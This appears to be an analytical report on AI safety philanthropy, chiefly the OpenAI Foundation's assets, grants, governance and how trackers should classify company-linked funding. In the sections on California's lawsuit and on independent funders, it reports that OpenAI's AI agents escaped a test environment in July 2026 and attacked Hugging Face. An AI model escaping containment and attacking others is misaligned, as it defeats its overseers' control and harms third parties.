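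It would be wrong to count all of Humanity AI's $500 million as new money for AI safety. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* shows that the partners are chiefly concerned with AI's effects on democracy, education, culture and work. They list security as a fifth area, but their examples are driverless cars and automated decisions about credit. The $500 million covers both a pooled fund and grants that each foundation makes separately, so it is not a single pot of new money.

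The first grants from the pooled fund confirm the emphasis. In May 2026 the coalition gave $8 million to 12 organisations, and the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes each grant. The money supports work on civil rights, journalism, workers' interests and public discussion of AI in libraries. The closest matches to catastrophic risk are $500,000 each for the Council on Foreign Relations and the Partnership on AI, whose broad work on AI may include it. Counting both grants in full as work on catastrophic risk gives a generous estimate of $1 million, an eighth of the round. In September Humanity AI (2026) offered another $10 million, only for projects on education, work, and the humanities and arts.

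The Packard Foundation is one of the coalition's ten partners, but it made its clearest gifts to AI safety outside the pooled fund, to the International Dialogues on AI Safety and the AI Safety Fund. The McGovern Foundation is not a partner, and its clearest contribution to AI safety was to the AI Safety Fund.

The Gates Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion on AI over two years, which is at least five times Humanity AI's average yearly spending. allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026) reports that roughly 40% each will go to education and health care, and 10% each to farming and digital infrastructure. These shares add up to 100%, leaving none for AI safety.

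The Hewlett Foundation has come closer to funding work on catastrophic risk. In July 2026 it announced $100 million over five years for security problems in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing (Hewlett Foundation, 2026). It wants to protect power grids, water systems and hospitals from attacks that use AI, and to reduce the dangers of new technologies while safeguards are still feasible. Some of this work concerns the misuse of AI to cause mass harm, but it also includes unrelated areas such as rules for quantum computing, and Hewlett emphasises near-term problems. Hewlett had already announced $10 million in exploratory grants in February and planned another $10 million through 2026. Until it describes those grants individually, a loose definition of AI safety could add up to $20 million to the 2026 total, and a strict one perhaps only a small part of that.

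## The OpenAI Foundation after the 2025 restructuring

The non-profit behind OpenAI paid $1 million into the AI Safety Fund in 2024 and ended that year with net assets of $14.0 million. By the end of 2025, it had been renamed the OpenAI Foundation and held about $167 billion, nearly all of it a claim on OpenAI's own shares. It could become the largest source of money for AI safety or remain a minor one, depending on how quickly its board turns shares into grants and how many of those grants concern severe risks.

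### Ownership and control

In October 2025 OpenAI converted its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission written into its charter. The non-profit still controls the company (Fortune, 2025). It received about 26% of the shares, then worth $130 billion, while Microsoft, employees and other investors hold the rest (KPBS, 2025). The non-profit also has rights to more shares.

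The Foundation has only a 26% stake in the company but controls it through a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint directors and also lets it remove them. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or, in most cases, create new shares that can vote on directors. Since control comes from the Class N shares, the Foundation should be able to sell ordinary shares to pay for grants without losing control.

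Nearly the same people sit on the boards of the Foundation and the company, however. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, chairs both. In July 2026 OpenAI added two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Until September 2026 the only Foundation director without a seat on the company's board was Zico Kolter, who also advises the Alignment Project. Most of the Foundation's directors therefore took part in the company decisions they review.

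### What California and Delaware required

OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California, so the attorneys general of both states reviewed the restructuring. OpenAI had first proposed to remove the non-profit from overseeing the business, but it dropped that plan after the two officials intervened, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In return for not objecting to the new plan, they secured a series of commitments:

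- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not weigh the financial interests of shareholders.
- The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the Foundation's board. It can halt the release of a model even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.
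- The committee's chair, currently Kolter, may not be a director of the company, but may attend its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
- Within a year of the restructuring, a second director must also serve only on the Foundation's board.
- The company must give the Foundation reasonable access to its staff and technology without charge. If they disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides.

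OpenAI must also give California 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, and the company must publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission.

None of these commitments sets a minimum for grants or reserves money for AI safety, so the Foundation's board could meet all of them and still give almost nothing to outside researchers. The attorneys general protected the Foundation's power over the company in some detail, but did little to make the Foundation independent as a donor.

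OpenAI may have met the late October 2026 deadline for a second separate director by appointing Paul Christiano, who helped invent a widely used method of training language models on human feedback while at OpenAI and left in 2021. He joined the Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee in September, according to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026). He satisfies Delaware's condition if he has no seat on the company's board. California's condition is narrower, requiring "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the non-profit) besides the chair. Read literally, that means someone who was already on the board in October 2025, and Christiano wasn't.

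### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California attorney general Rob Bonta, whose office had negotiated the agreement, sued OpenAI over an incident in July. OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

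The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), citing the trade publication CyberScoop, reports that the suit names both the OpenAI Foundation and the company, OpenAI Group, as defendants. The state claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke California's unfair competition law by developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Neither claim concerns the Foundation's grants. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

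The case could still affect the Foundation's finances. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The Foundation owns about a quarter of the company, so it would bear part of any loss. Bonta also supervises charitable assets in California, including those of the Foundation, his opponent in court.

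### What the $167 billion consists of

On 1 December 2026, The New York Times reported on the foundation's first tax filing since the restructuring. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) lists the foundation's holdings at the end of 2025 as about $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to shares. If the first figure covers the 26% stake, the whole company was worth about $540 billion.

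Donations to the non-profit in 2025 account for little of the rise from $14.0 million. The non-profit already controlled OpenAI in 2024, but its tax return showed almost none of the value of that control. The restructuring turned much of this value into shares with a price. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, warned in WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) that tax forms were poorly suited to showing what OpenAI does and how far its activities serve its charitable purpose. The forms are more useful for tracking what the non-profit pays out, which is the figure needed for a tally of philanthropy.

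Some critics doubt that the non-profit received everything it was owed. A coalition that includes the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, has asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to commission an independent valuation of the non-profit's assets before OpenAI sells shares to the public. The states had already examined the question. Delaware hired its own financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to analyse the restructuring, and California's agreement depended on the terms being fair or reasonable to the non-profit.

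The value of the stake also varies a lot. By September 2026 it was close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign whose report on the restructuring was written by lawyers and advocates from Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. At the year-end valuation, a 1% change in OpenAI's share price changes the value of the Foundation's stake by about $1.4 billion, more than the $1 billion it planned to spend in a year.

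OpenAI has suggested that AI companies give the US government 5% stakes, which could directly reduce the Foundation's holding. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not clarified whether its 5% would come from new shares or from existing ones, such as the Foundation's. At the year-end valuation, 5% of OpenAI was worth about $27 billion.

### Grants and pledges

According to WTOP News, OpenAI's non-profit spent $51 million in 2018, when it still ran the research laboratory, and $3.3 million in 2019, after OpenAI had set up its commercial arm. In 2024 it gave $7.6 million in grants, of which about $6.3 million went to AI safety. In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations.

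Observer reported that $40.5 million of the 2025 grants went to 208 non-profits through an initiative for community organisations, later called the People-First AI Fund. That left about $500,000 for everything else, including any AI safety grants, or at most $1 million allowing for rounding. So the non-profit's total giving rose more than fivefold while its giving to AI safety fell by over 80%, perhaps to nothing.

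OpenAI announced $5.1 million in Superalignment grants that it did not report in the non-profit's 2024 return. The 2025 figure also rules out one explanation for the omission, that the non-profit paid much of the money in 2025.

The source of the $41 million is less clear. The sum is nearly three times what the non-profit had left at the end of 2024, so the non-profit must have raised new cash from the company, from investors or by selling shares. The grants would plainly be company money if the company gave the cash, but if the non-profit sold shares, they would be closer to the giving of any founder who sells stock to fund a foundation.

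The Foundation's pledges are much larger than its past grants. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to AI resilience, its programme for managing the risks of advanced AI, but it set no deadline and did not say how it would divide the money. In March 2026 Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to "invest at least $1 billion" over the next year in those two programmes, as well as in jobs and the economy and in community groups. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion would take 25 years to spend, or longer if much of the annual total went to jobs and community groups.

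The year Taylor referred to runs until March 2027, so some of the $1 billion may belong in the total for 2027, although press reports sometimes describe it as spending for 2026.

The Foundation has since announced several sets of grants:

| Purpose | Amount | Stage |
|---|---:|---|
| Alzheimer's and other life sciences research | $100 million | Announced in April 2026 |
| AI resilience | More than $130 million | Being finalised in June 2026 |
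| Public health data | More than $125 million | Announced in September 2026 |
| Community groups, arts and local journalism | $50 million | Recipients named in October 2026 |

The health data grants pay for open scientific datasets, such as one to help predict how the body absorbs drugs (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026). The community money goes to 163 organisations (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). Both are grants to outside organisations, but neither concerns catastrophic risk. Of the more than $405 million in the table, only the AI resilience money could count as AI safety philanthropy.

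The Foundation may have approved far more than this. In December 2026, TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a short item from a Chinese business news site, reported that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and had already paid out several hundred million dollars. If that is right, the Foundation approved its $1 billion about four months ahead of schedule. The item credits the figures to the tax filing, but a filing for 2025 would not normally cover grants approved in 2026. The figures seem more likely to have come from a Foundation spokesperson, whom the item cites on another point. Until the Foundation publishes them, it would be better to treat the $1 billion as probable and leave the payments out of a careful total, since nobody has said which programmes received them.

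In September 2026 OpenAI the company, not the Foundation, committed $1 billion to cyberdefence for operators of essential services, as described in The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). This commitment is easy to confuse with the Foundation's own $1 billion. The company is offering AI tools, training and technical help, so much of the value may be in-kind support, and adding it to the Foundation's total would mix charitable grants with company services.

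### How much of AI resilience is AI safety?

Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the AI resilience programme. In March 2026 the Foundation assigned it biosecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on children and young people. By June the Foundation had added cybersecurity. Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that OpenAI's early team had expected a good outcome to depend mainly on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). He now considers alignment only one part of the task. He compares AI to electricity, which became safe through insulated wires, circuit breakers, testing bodies and a national electrical code.

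AI model safety fits the definition of AI safety philanthropy best. Zaremba wants to support independent institutions that evaluate models, public infrastructure to verify that companies deploy them safely, and alignment research. He warns of models that "break out", deceive people or pursue goals nobody gave them, which is the loss of control that most concerns safety researchers.

The biosecurity grants are also meant to address a catastrophic risk, since an engineered pandemic could kill enormous numbers of people and AI may help someone design the pathogen. But Zaremba gives priority to defences that work against any pathogen, including protective equipment and indoor air cleaning, which would be just as useful in a natural outbreak. The grants would count in a tally of funding for global catastrophic risks, such as Manifund's figure for Coefficient Giving, but not in one limited to AI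 research.

The cybersecurity work is harder to classify. The Foundation intends to help important organisations that cannot afford strong defences, and to prepare for new security problems that very advanced AI may bring. Protecting a power grid from an AI-assisted attack could count, but routine help with patching a small organisation's software probably should not. Research on how young people use AI doesn't count, because it does not concern mass harm.

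Zaremba gave no amounts for the four areas and named no recipients. If the $130 million were divided equally, a strict count of AI safety funding would include only the $32.5 million for model safety, while a broad count that added biosecurity and cybersecurity would reach $97.5 million. Even the strict figure would exceed the $30 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund spent on AI safety in 2023. However, there is no evidence that the division is equal, and a different one could change both totals.

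Based on the June announcement alone, only an unknown part of the $130 million can be firmly tied to catastrophic risk. Manifund's forecast of $250 million for 2026 is nearly twice the full $130 million. The forecast could prove correct if the Foundation approves more grants, but it should stay separate from payments that the Foundation or its grantees have documented.

### The payout and the 5% rule

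US law generally requires a private foundation to pay out about 5% of its investment assets each year. For assets of $167 billion, that would be about $8.4 billion. The OpenAI Foundation's grants in 2025 were about 0.02% of its year-end assets. The $1 billion planned in March 2026 is about 0.6% of $167 billion.

Despite its name, the Foundation does not have to meet the 5% minimum, because it has filed its tax returns as a public charity. Charities usually qualify for that status by raising money from many donors or by doing certain work, such as running a school or hospital. The Foundation is an unusual public charity because it received almost no contributions in 2024 and now depends on a single enormous holding.

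Its status as a public charity also helps the Foundation keep control of OpenAI. A private foundation and its insiders together may generally own no more than 20% of a company's voting shares. If the tax authorities reclassified the Foundation as a private foundation, it might have to give up much of that control and pay out more. Its directors therefore have good reason to protect its current status even if they intend to give generously.

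The comparison with 5% is rough. The Foundation held its new stake for only about two months of 2025, and a private foundation normally has until the end of the following year to pay out what it owes, so the $1 billion plan is a fairer comparison than the $41 million. The law also excludes assets that a foundation uses directly for its charitable work from the 5% calculation, and the OpenAI Foundation could argue that this exclusion covers shares which give it control over the safety of advanced AI.

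The shares are also hard to turn into cash because they do not trade on a stock exchange, and the rights to further shares may not produce cash for years. Without those rights, 5% comes to about $7.0 billion, still seven times the planned $1 billion. To raise that much each year, the Foundation would have to sell 5% of its equity to private buyers, and a sale that large might lower the price. But OpenAI has sold shares to private investors for years, so buyers exist, and a stock market listing, which Dina reports could come in 2027, would make sales easier.

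A new organisation may also struggle to spend billions of dollars well, and the Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026. AI safety could not absorb such sums quickly, since $8.4 billion is at least 11 times what Coefficient Giving's comparison implies the whole field received in 2024. These are good reasons to build up slowly, but they do not explain why the Foundation gave almost nothing to AI safety in 2025. It could have spread $10 million across a few dozen existing research groups, and even that would have been a large increase.

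*Not For Private Gain* points to a tension between this pace and OpenAI's own forecasts. Altman has said he expects the company to have an internal system he would call artificial general intelligence by the end of 2026. If he is right, money spent on safety in 2026 should do more good than the same amount spent ten years later, when the most important decisions may already have been made. The objection is weaker for someone who doubts the forecast, or who expects the shares to grow enough to fund far more research later.

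### A charity with its own mission, or an arm of the company?

The legal case for treating the Foundation as a charity in its own right is fairly strong. Its directors owe their duties to the non-profit, its mission and the public, and they can dismiss the company's board. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter sent to Bonta before the final deal, accused critics of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

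Some of the Foundation's conduct supports this view. Jacob Trefethen, who leads its life sciences programme, came from Coefficient Giving, where he oversaw more than $500 million in grants. The Foundation's community grantees can choose any AI tool or none, so they don't have to become OpenAI customers. In Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Kolter testified in 2026 that the Safety and Security Committee had twice formally requested delays to models and had met no resistance.

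Christiano's appointment is further evidence of independence. When he joined the board, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk of a catastrophic loss of control to an acceptable level. A company that wanted only compliant directors would be unlikely to have chosen him. But he has only one of many votes, and a director's opinions do not change where the Foundation's wealth comes from.

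Critics argue that the non-profit's control over the company is mainly nominal. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that it was "illusory" because the non-profit had never visibly imposed its values on the company. Kolter's testimony that the committee delayed models is partly evidence against this. But nobody outside OpenAI knows which models were delayed, for how long or why, so it is hard to tell whether the committee overruled the company on something important or asked for a few more days of testing.

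Not For Private Gain adds that there is no public sign that the Foundation has staff to help the committee oversee the company, although it has hired people to make grants. When a lawyer at the Musk trial asked about staff for safety research, Taylor replied that the company "ensures safety" and that the non-profit is a "grantmaking organization". The campaign considers this a retreat from the 2025 commitments. It is awkward for the Foundation as an overseer but does little harm to its claim to be a philanthropic funder, since such funders make grants.

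The overlap in people matters more for a tally. Three of the five senior hires Taylor announced in March 2026 had worked at OpenAI, including Zaremba, who decides which safety projects to support. Vélez and Vince, who joined both boards in July, run companies that are OpenAI customers. The Foundation is a company-linked funder on two grounds, because it shares most of its board with an AI company and depends on that company's stock. These links don't show that anyone has steered a grant to protect the company.

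Critics also worry that the Foundation will pay for things the company would otherwise have paid for itself. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a non-profit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute through their commercial arms, according to Not For Private Gain, while OpenAI's share came from its charity. If the company would have joined anyway, the Foundation's contribution saved it money without increasing what RAISE US received.

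The same could happen with AI safety. Zaremba plans to fund independent evaluations of AI models, and AI companies sometimes pay for such tests themselves. If a Foundation grant paid for tests that OpenAI would otherwise have bought, the tester would have no more money than before, but the payment would appear in the yearly total as a gift instead of a fee.

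## The case for counting every outside grant, in one total or on separate lines

A total meant to show how much money outside researchers have to work with should include grants from the OpenAI Foundation, despite its ties to OpenAI, and grants from Google or Anthropic. On this view, a grant counts if it went to people outside the funder and did not buy a product or service.

A grant pays for the same work whoever provides it. Carnegie Mellon University received $950,000 from OpenAI's non-profit in 2024, and one of its professors was among Schmidt Sciences' first 27 grantees in 2025. Both grants can pay for students, staff time and computing. A total that included only the second would leave out money that the university could spend on safety research.

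Donors who compare causes by neglectedness also need to know about company money. OpenAI's commitment to the Alignment Project was nearly half of the new funding the project announced in February 2026. A foundation that wanted to support mathematical work on alignment, but counted only what private donors had given, would underestimate how much funding that work receives and might offer money to a project that already had a funder.

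On its own, this argument would also apply to evaluation fees, since researchers can spend those too. Supporters of inclusion therefore still need the condition that the recipient owes nothing in return, which excludes fees without excluding any funder because of its business.

### Companies in general statistics of giving

General statistics on charity already include company giving. Giving USA, a yearly estimate of American charitable giving, covers individuals, foundations, estates and corporations, according to the Lilly Family School of Philanthropy. Its estimate for 2020 was $471.44 billion. *What, why and how do companies give?* (Burlingame and Sargeant, 2010) puts the corporate share at 5%. That share includes cash, in-kind gifts and grants by company foundations, but not sponsorship or cause-related marketing, in which a company uses a charity's cause to promote its products.

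Nonprofit Quarterly's *What Gives* explains that Giving USA also leaves out government grants and contracts and the money that United Ways distribute. United Ways are local charities that collect donations and share them among other charities, much as a pooled fund does. Giving USA presumably counts those donations when people make them, so adding the payouts would count the same money twice.

Giving USA is a good precedent for including companies, but its other counting rules are a poor model. It counts only donations to 501(c)(3) organisations, the US tax class for charities, so it would miss a grant to an individual or to a foreign institute such as Mila. It also does not track gifts to state universities, such as OpenAI's grantee the University of California, Berkeley, because there is no national list of the public bodies that receive such gifts.

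The precedent is also weaker in a small field like AI safety. If companies supply a twentieth of all American giving, spread over every kind of cause, including them barely changes the total, and few recipients study the company that funds them. The companies' share of AI safety funding could be much larger, and many grantees study their funders' products.

### What AI safety trackers do

Manifund's bulletin is fairly inclusive but has no clear rule about companies. Its main table has rows for the OpenAI Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, but none for the AI Safety Fund or the companies' own grant programmes. Independence doesn't explain the difference, because the OpenAI Foundation is more closely tied to an AI company than the AI Safety Fund was while Meridian ran it. Size doesn't explain it either, because the table has a row for BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that plans to grant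 only about $4 million in 2026.

The bulletin's introduction gives no reason for the omission. Manifund probably left the fund out because it wrote the bulletin for people who want to apply for money, donate or work in grantmaking, and a fund spending its last few million dollars on narrow projects has little to offer them. The omission makes sense for those readers, but anyone who adds up the rows will get a total that is too low for the field.

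*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) goes much further towards inclusion. This forum post models scenarios for how much money could reach AI safety over the next decade. Its main result includes only two sources, the OpenAI Foundation's stake and the wealth of Anthropic's founders. In the base case, they would make $6.84 billion available for strict AI safety work in 2028, of which the field could responsibly use only $0.92 billion that year. The whole field had $0.22 billion in 2025.

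Chuzeville assumes, without arguing for it, that this money counts as philanthropic capital. The figures depend on guesses about share prices and donors' choices, and Chuzeville warns that they are not a forecast. The definition could still matter a lot, because a rule against counting wealth held in AI companies' shares would exclude every dollar of the model's main result.

### Separate lines for separate sources

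A tracker can also count all the money but report it by source, as government statisticians do for research spending. Their international guide, the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, divides funders into five sectors: business, government, higher education, private non-profit organisations and the rest of the world.

A funder's sector depends on more than its legal form. The OECD manual's chapter *Institutional sectors and classifications for R&D statistics* (2015) assigns a non-profit to the business sector if businesses control it or if it mainly serves them, as with trade associations and industry-controlled research institutes. *Glossary: Business enterprise sector* (2022), from the EU statistics office Eurostat, also places non-profits that mainly serve businesses in that sector. A charity that neither business nor government controls belongs to the private non-profit sector, even if companies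 donate to it.

The United States collects similar figures from universities through the *Higher Education Research and Development Survey FY 2025* (HERD), run by NCSES, the National Science Foundation's statistics centre. Universities report research money from for-profit companies on one row and money from non-profits on another. NCSES tells them to put money from a company's own foundation on the non-profit row, a rule it also used in 2023.

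Grants from a foundation that a company controls therefore count as business money under the OECD's rules, non-profit money in HERD and corporate giving in Giving USA. The OECD's approach is the most useful for tracking AI safety funding. A tracker that copied HERD would hide company influence whenever a company paid through a charity.

Both the OECD and NCSES want statisticians to record the original source of the money where possible. In a passage on European Union funding, the OECD lets statisticians treat an intermediary that hands out grants from several funders as the source, but prefers them to trace the money back to the original payer.

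The OECD also strongly recommends collecting figures from the people who do the research, because they know how much they spent, where it came from and in which year they spent it. AI safety trackers mostly rely on funders' lists and announcements instead. A survey of grantees could fill some gaps in the public record, such as how much each of the AI Safety Fund's 11 grantees has received. But the grantees probably don't know how much of that money came from Google.

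### Grants and contracts

A tracker has to remove payments for goods and services before sorting the remaining money by source. NCSES asks universities to divide their outside research money into contracts and grants. A contract requires the university to provide a good or service that benefits the sponsor, who specifies what it will receive and gains the rights to the results. With a grant, the university owes only periodic reports.

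The OECD makes nearly the same distinction, between "exchange" and "transfer" funds. It allows the funder to set some conditions on a transfer, such as holding researchers to the project they described or requiring them to publish their results, as long as the funder gains no significant rights over the outcome.

Under this test, a company can't turn a purchase into a gift by sharing the results. If a government agency buys research and gives away all the rights, the OECD still classifies the payment as an exchange. By the same reasoning, a company that pays someone to evaluate its model has still paid an evaluation fee, even if it lets the evaluator publish everything.

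### Four payments under these rules

The table applies the three systems to four kinds of payment. Several entries are judgements, because nobody wrote these rules with AI safety in mind.

| Payment | OECD | NCSES (HERD) | Giving USA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's payment into the AI Safety Fund | Business | Business | Corporate giving, if paid to a charity |
| A Schmidt Sciences grant | Private non-profit | Non-profit or "other" | Foundation giving |
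| An OpenAI Foundation grant | Probably private non-profit | Non-profit | Unclear |
| Free computing credits from a company | Left out of the total | Probably left out | Corporate giving, in kind |

A payment from Google into the AI Safety Fund is business money and, on present evidence, a grant. The money is harder to classify once the fund pays it out. A tracker who followed the OECD's preference would put Google's share under business and Jaan Tallinn's under private donors, but the Frontier Model Forum has not published each funder's share.

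The fallback is to treat the intermediary as the source, which makes the classification depend on the grant's date. Meridian was a separate non-profit, so grants it made before June 2025 would probably count as private non-profit money. The Forum is a trade association of AI companies, so its later grants would count as business money even if they came from the same donations. Giving USA's definition creates a similar problem, because a company's gift to Meridian Prime went to a charity but a payment to the Forum would not. It seems best to give the fund its own line, labelled as mixed, until the contributors disclose their amounts.

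Tracing grants to their source could also move some of them off a company's line. If Eric Schmidt paid for any of the Superalignment grants, those belong on the line for private donors, with a note that OpenAI set the topics.

Schmidt Sciences is the simplest of the four to classify. No company is known to control the foundation, and the OECD's tests concern control and service to business, so Schmidt's career at Google does not affect the result. The only oddity is that, for HERD, NCSES tells universities to report gifts that donors designate for research under "all other sources", the row that also holds money from foreign governments. Schmidt Sciences usually makes its awards as gifts, so some of them may be counted there instead of in the non-profit figures.

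### A charity that controls a company

The rules give no clear answer for the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation's grants fit into HERD only because NCSES asks whether the payer is a for-profit organisation, not who controls it. The OECD considers control, but its rule covers charities controlled by companies, whereas the Foundation controls a company. On a literal reading, the Foundation is therefore a private non-profit funder. The OECD suggests that statisticians also record whether an organisation controls others, but does not say this should change its sector.

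The closest comparison in the manual is a university that owns a spin-off company. The OECD places the company in the business sector but leaves the university in higher education, which supports treating the Foundation as a charity. But the Foundation shares most of its board with OpenAI and holds nearly all its wealth in OpenAI shares, and universities do not normally have such close ties to a spin-off. A statistician could argue that the shared directors give OpenAI's leaders practical control of the Foundation, which would put its grants in the business sector. Outsiders would find that hard to prove or disprove, because the same people make decisions for both organisations.

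The other test, whether the Foundation mainly serves business, favours treating it as a charity for now. Its documented grants have gone largely to community groups and health research, which do little for OpenAI's sales. That could change if the Foundation began paying for many model evaluations that OpenAI would otherwise buy.

How the Foundation raises its cash may also matter. The OECD treats a research institute's profits from selling goods as the institute's own money, even though the money came from customers. By the same logic, the proceeds of a share sale would be the Foundation's own money, but cash that OpenAI gave it for grants would not.

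Giving USA's categories do not settle the question either. Giving USA counts grants by foundations, but the OpenAI Foundation files its tax returns as a public charity. Giving USA might therefore treat it like a United Way, as a recipient of gifts and not a giver, and leave out its grants entirely.

A separate line for the Foundation avoids forcing it into either group. The label should say that the Foundation is linked to OpenAI through both its board and its shares. The OECD encourages countries to disclose how they classify funders so that others can understand differences in the data, and AI safety trackers could easily do the same.

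### Credits on a line of their own

The statistical systems differ most on computing credits. The OECD leaves donated laboratory equipment and materials out of research totals because no money changes hands, though it lets countries record their market value separately. The same reasoning applies to credits, although they are not equipment. HERD measures what universities spend, so it should not include credits that cost a university nothing either.

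Statistics of giving, by contrast, include gifts in kind. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Survey of Charitable Giving by Major US Companies Was Conducted* says the newspaper asked companies to report gifts of their products separately from cash. Companies were to value the products at their fair market price, not the cost of production, a rule that works better for canned food than for computing credits.

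A separate line for non-cash gifts would satisfy both traditions, but whoever maintains the tracker must still decide whether to include it in the total. Leaving it out seems better, because these gifts can't be used to pay salaries and a few large ones could outweigh the cash from most funders. NVIDIA's commitment to British research, for example, averages $50 million a year at the company's own valuation, five times the size of Schmidt Sciences' first round.

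Cash that a grantee spends on computing should still count as cash. The exception might be a company grant that the recipient has to spend on the company's own models. That money goes back to the company, so the grant is effectively a package of credits.

### Reputation

Counting company grants as philanthropy could help AI companies buy a reputation for generosity cheaply. The AI Safety Fund's $10 million is trivial for Google or Microsoft, but a single total would combine it with money from donors who have no AI models to sell. A company could then cite its place among the field's funders when regulators or journalists questioned its safety record.

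Reporting the money on separate lines answers this objection well, because it shows readers which money came from AI companies and how little of it there was. Leaving the money out would also hide any dependence on the companies, which their critics should want to know about. If AI companies came to provide a third of researchers' budgets, a total limited to independent donors would not show it.

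The reply is weaker where companies don't disclose what they give. US companies must report grants made through their own foundations but not their direct gifts, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How the Chronicle's Annual Survey of Giving by America's Largest Corporations*, so some of the company lines would be incomplete. Journalists and donors may also quote the grand total and ignore the separate lines. A tracker can make that less likely by printing the subtotal for independent donors first, with the company lines and the grand total below.

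A funder can look generous at little cost by announcing a large sum and then paying it slowly or not at all. A tracker that counts only documented payments removes most of that benefit.

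## The case for counting only money independent of AI companies

AI companies can stop making grants at any time. Some people use the philanthropic total to judge how much outside scrutiny would continue if the companies stopped. For that purpose, the total should exclude company money, even when that money funds excellent research.

Suppose outside researchers receive $100 million in a year, $40 million of it from AI companies. A government that relies on non-profits to check the companies' safety claims needs to know that only $60 million would remain if the companies stopped giving, whether because they lost interest or because a damaging report offended them. If it saw only the $100 million total, it would overestimate how secure the researchers' funding is.

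This also partly answers the argument from neglectedness. Companies' spending on safety research does not add to the budgets of evaluators that refuse their money, so a donor who counts it may underestimate how much help those evaluators need. The spending may even raise the evaluators' costs if it increases demand for the same few experts. METR already competes with the leading laboratories for staff, as Barnes explained.

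Companies can also make grants to meet commitments, as when the AI Safety Fund helped four companies keep their White House pledge, or to head off stricter laws. The second motive is hard to prove for any particular grant and would not make the research worse, but a company that gives to prevent a law has less reason to continue once the law has passed or is no longer likely.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, is also wary of self-regulation, saying of AI companies in an interview that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves" (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Even the Frontier Model Forum uses the phrase "philanthropic partners" only for the foundations and individuals that back the AI Safety Fund, not for the four companies. The Forum may only have wanted to distinguish its members from everyone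 else, but a tracker that leaves the four companies out of philanthropy is following the fund's own wording.

Independent money has limits too, because a donor can keep an investigator in business but may not be able to get it access to a company's records. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a non-profit, to help analyse the breach. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November, according to Smith, and Berger said that organisations of this kind would not exist without philanthropy. But OpenAI still chose which organisations to invite.

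### Organisations that refuse or limit company money

METR has one of the strictest policies. It has taken no funding from AI companies, and it "cannot accept donations made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". METR's *Why donate?* explains that the organisation relies on a wide range of independent donors to keep its evaluations trustworthy. The words "at the direction of" also cover gifts made through donor-advised funds, which wealthy employees often use. These are charities that hold a donor's money and pay it out on the donor's advice.

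The AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, refuses all corporate donors, including "tech companies whose practices and products our work is dedicated to examining". It depends on foundations instead. Most of their money supports its general work rather than particular projects, which limits the foundations' influence as well.

Encode, an advocacy group, refuses money from corporations and from executives at the leading AI companies but accepts gifts from their rank-and-file employees. It says these donors strongly want their own industry regulated. People from Encode also helped write the Not For Private Gain report on the OpenAI Foundation.

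The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) makes the same exception for ordinary employees. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched it in January 2026 to promote independent audits of AI companies. By then it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for two years' work, according to Kahn (2026) in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. Brundage described the employees who had donated as "people who know where the bodies are buried". He wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that no donor provides a majority of the money.

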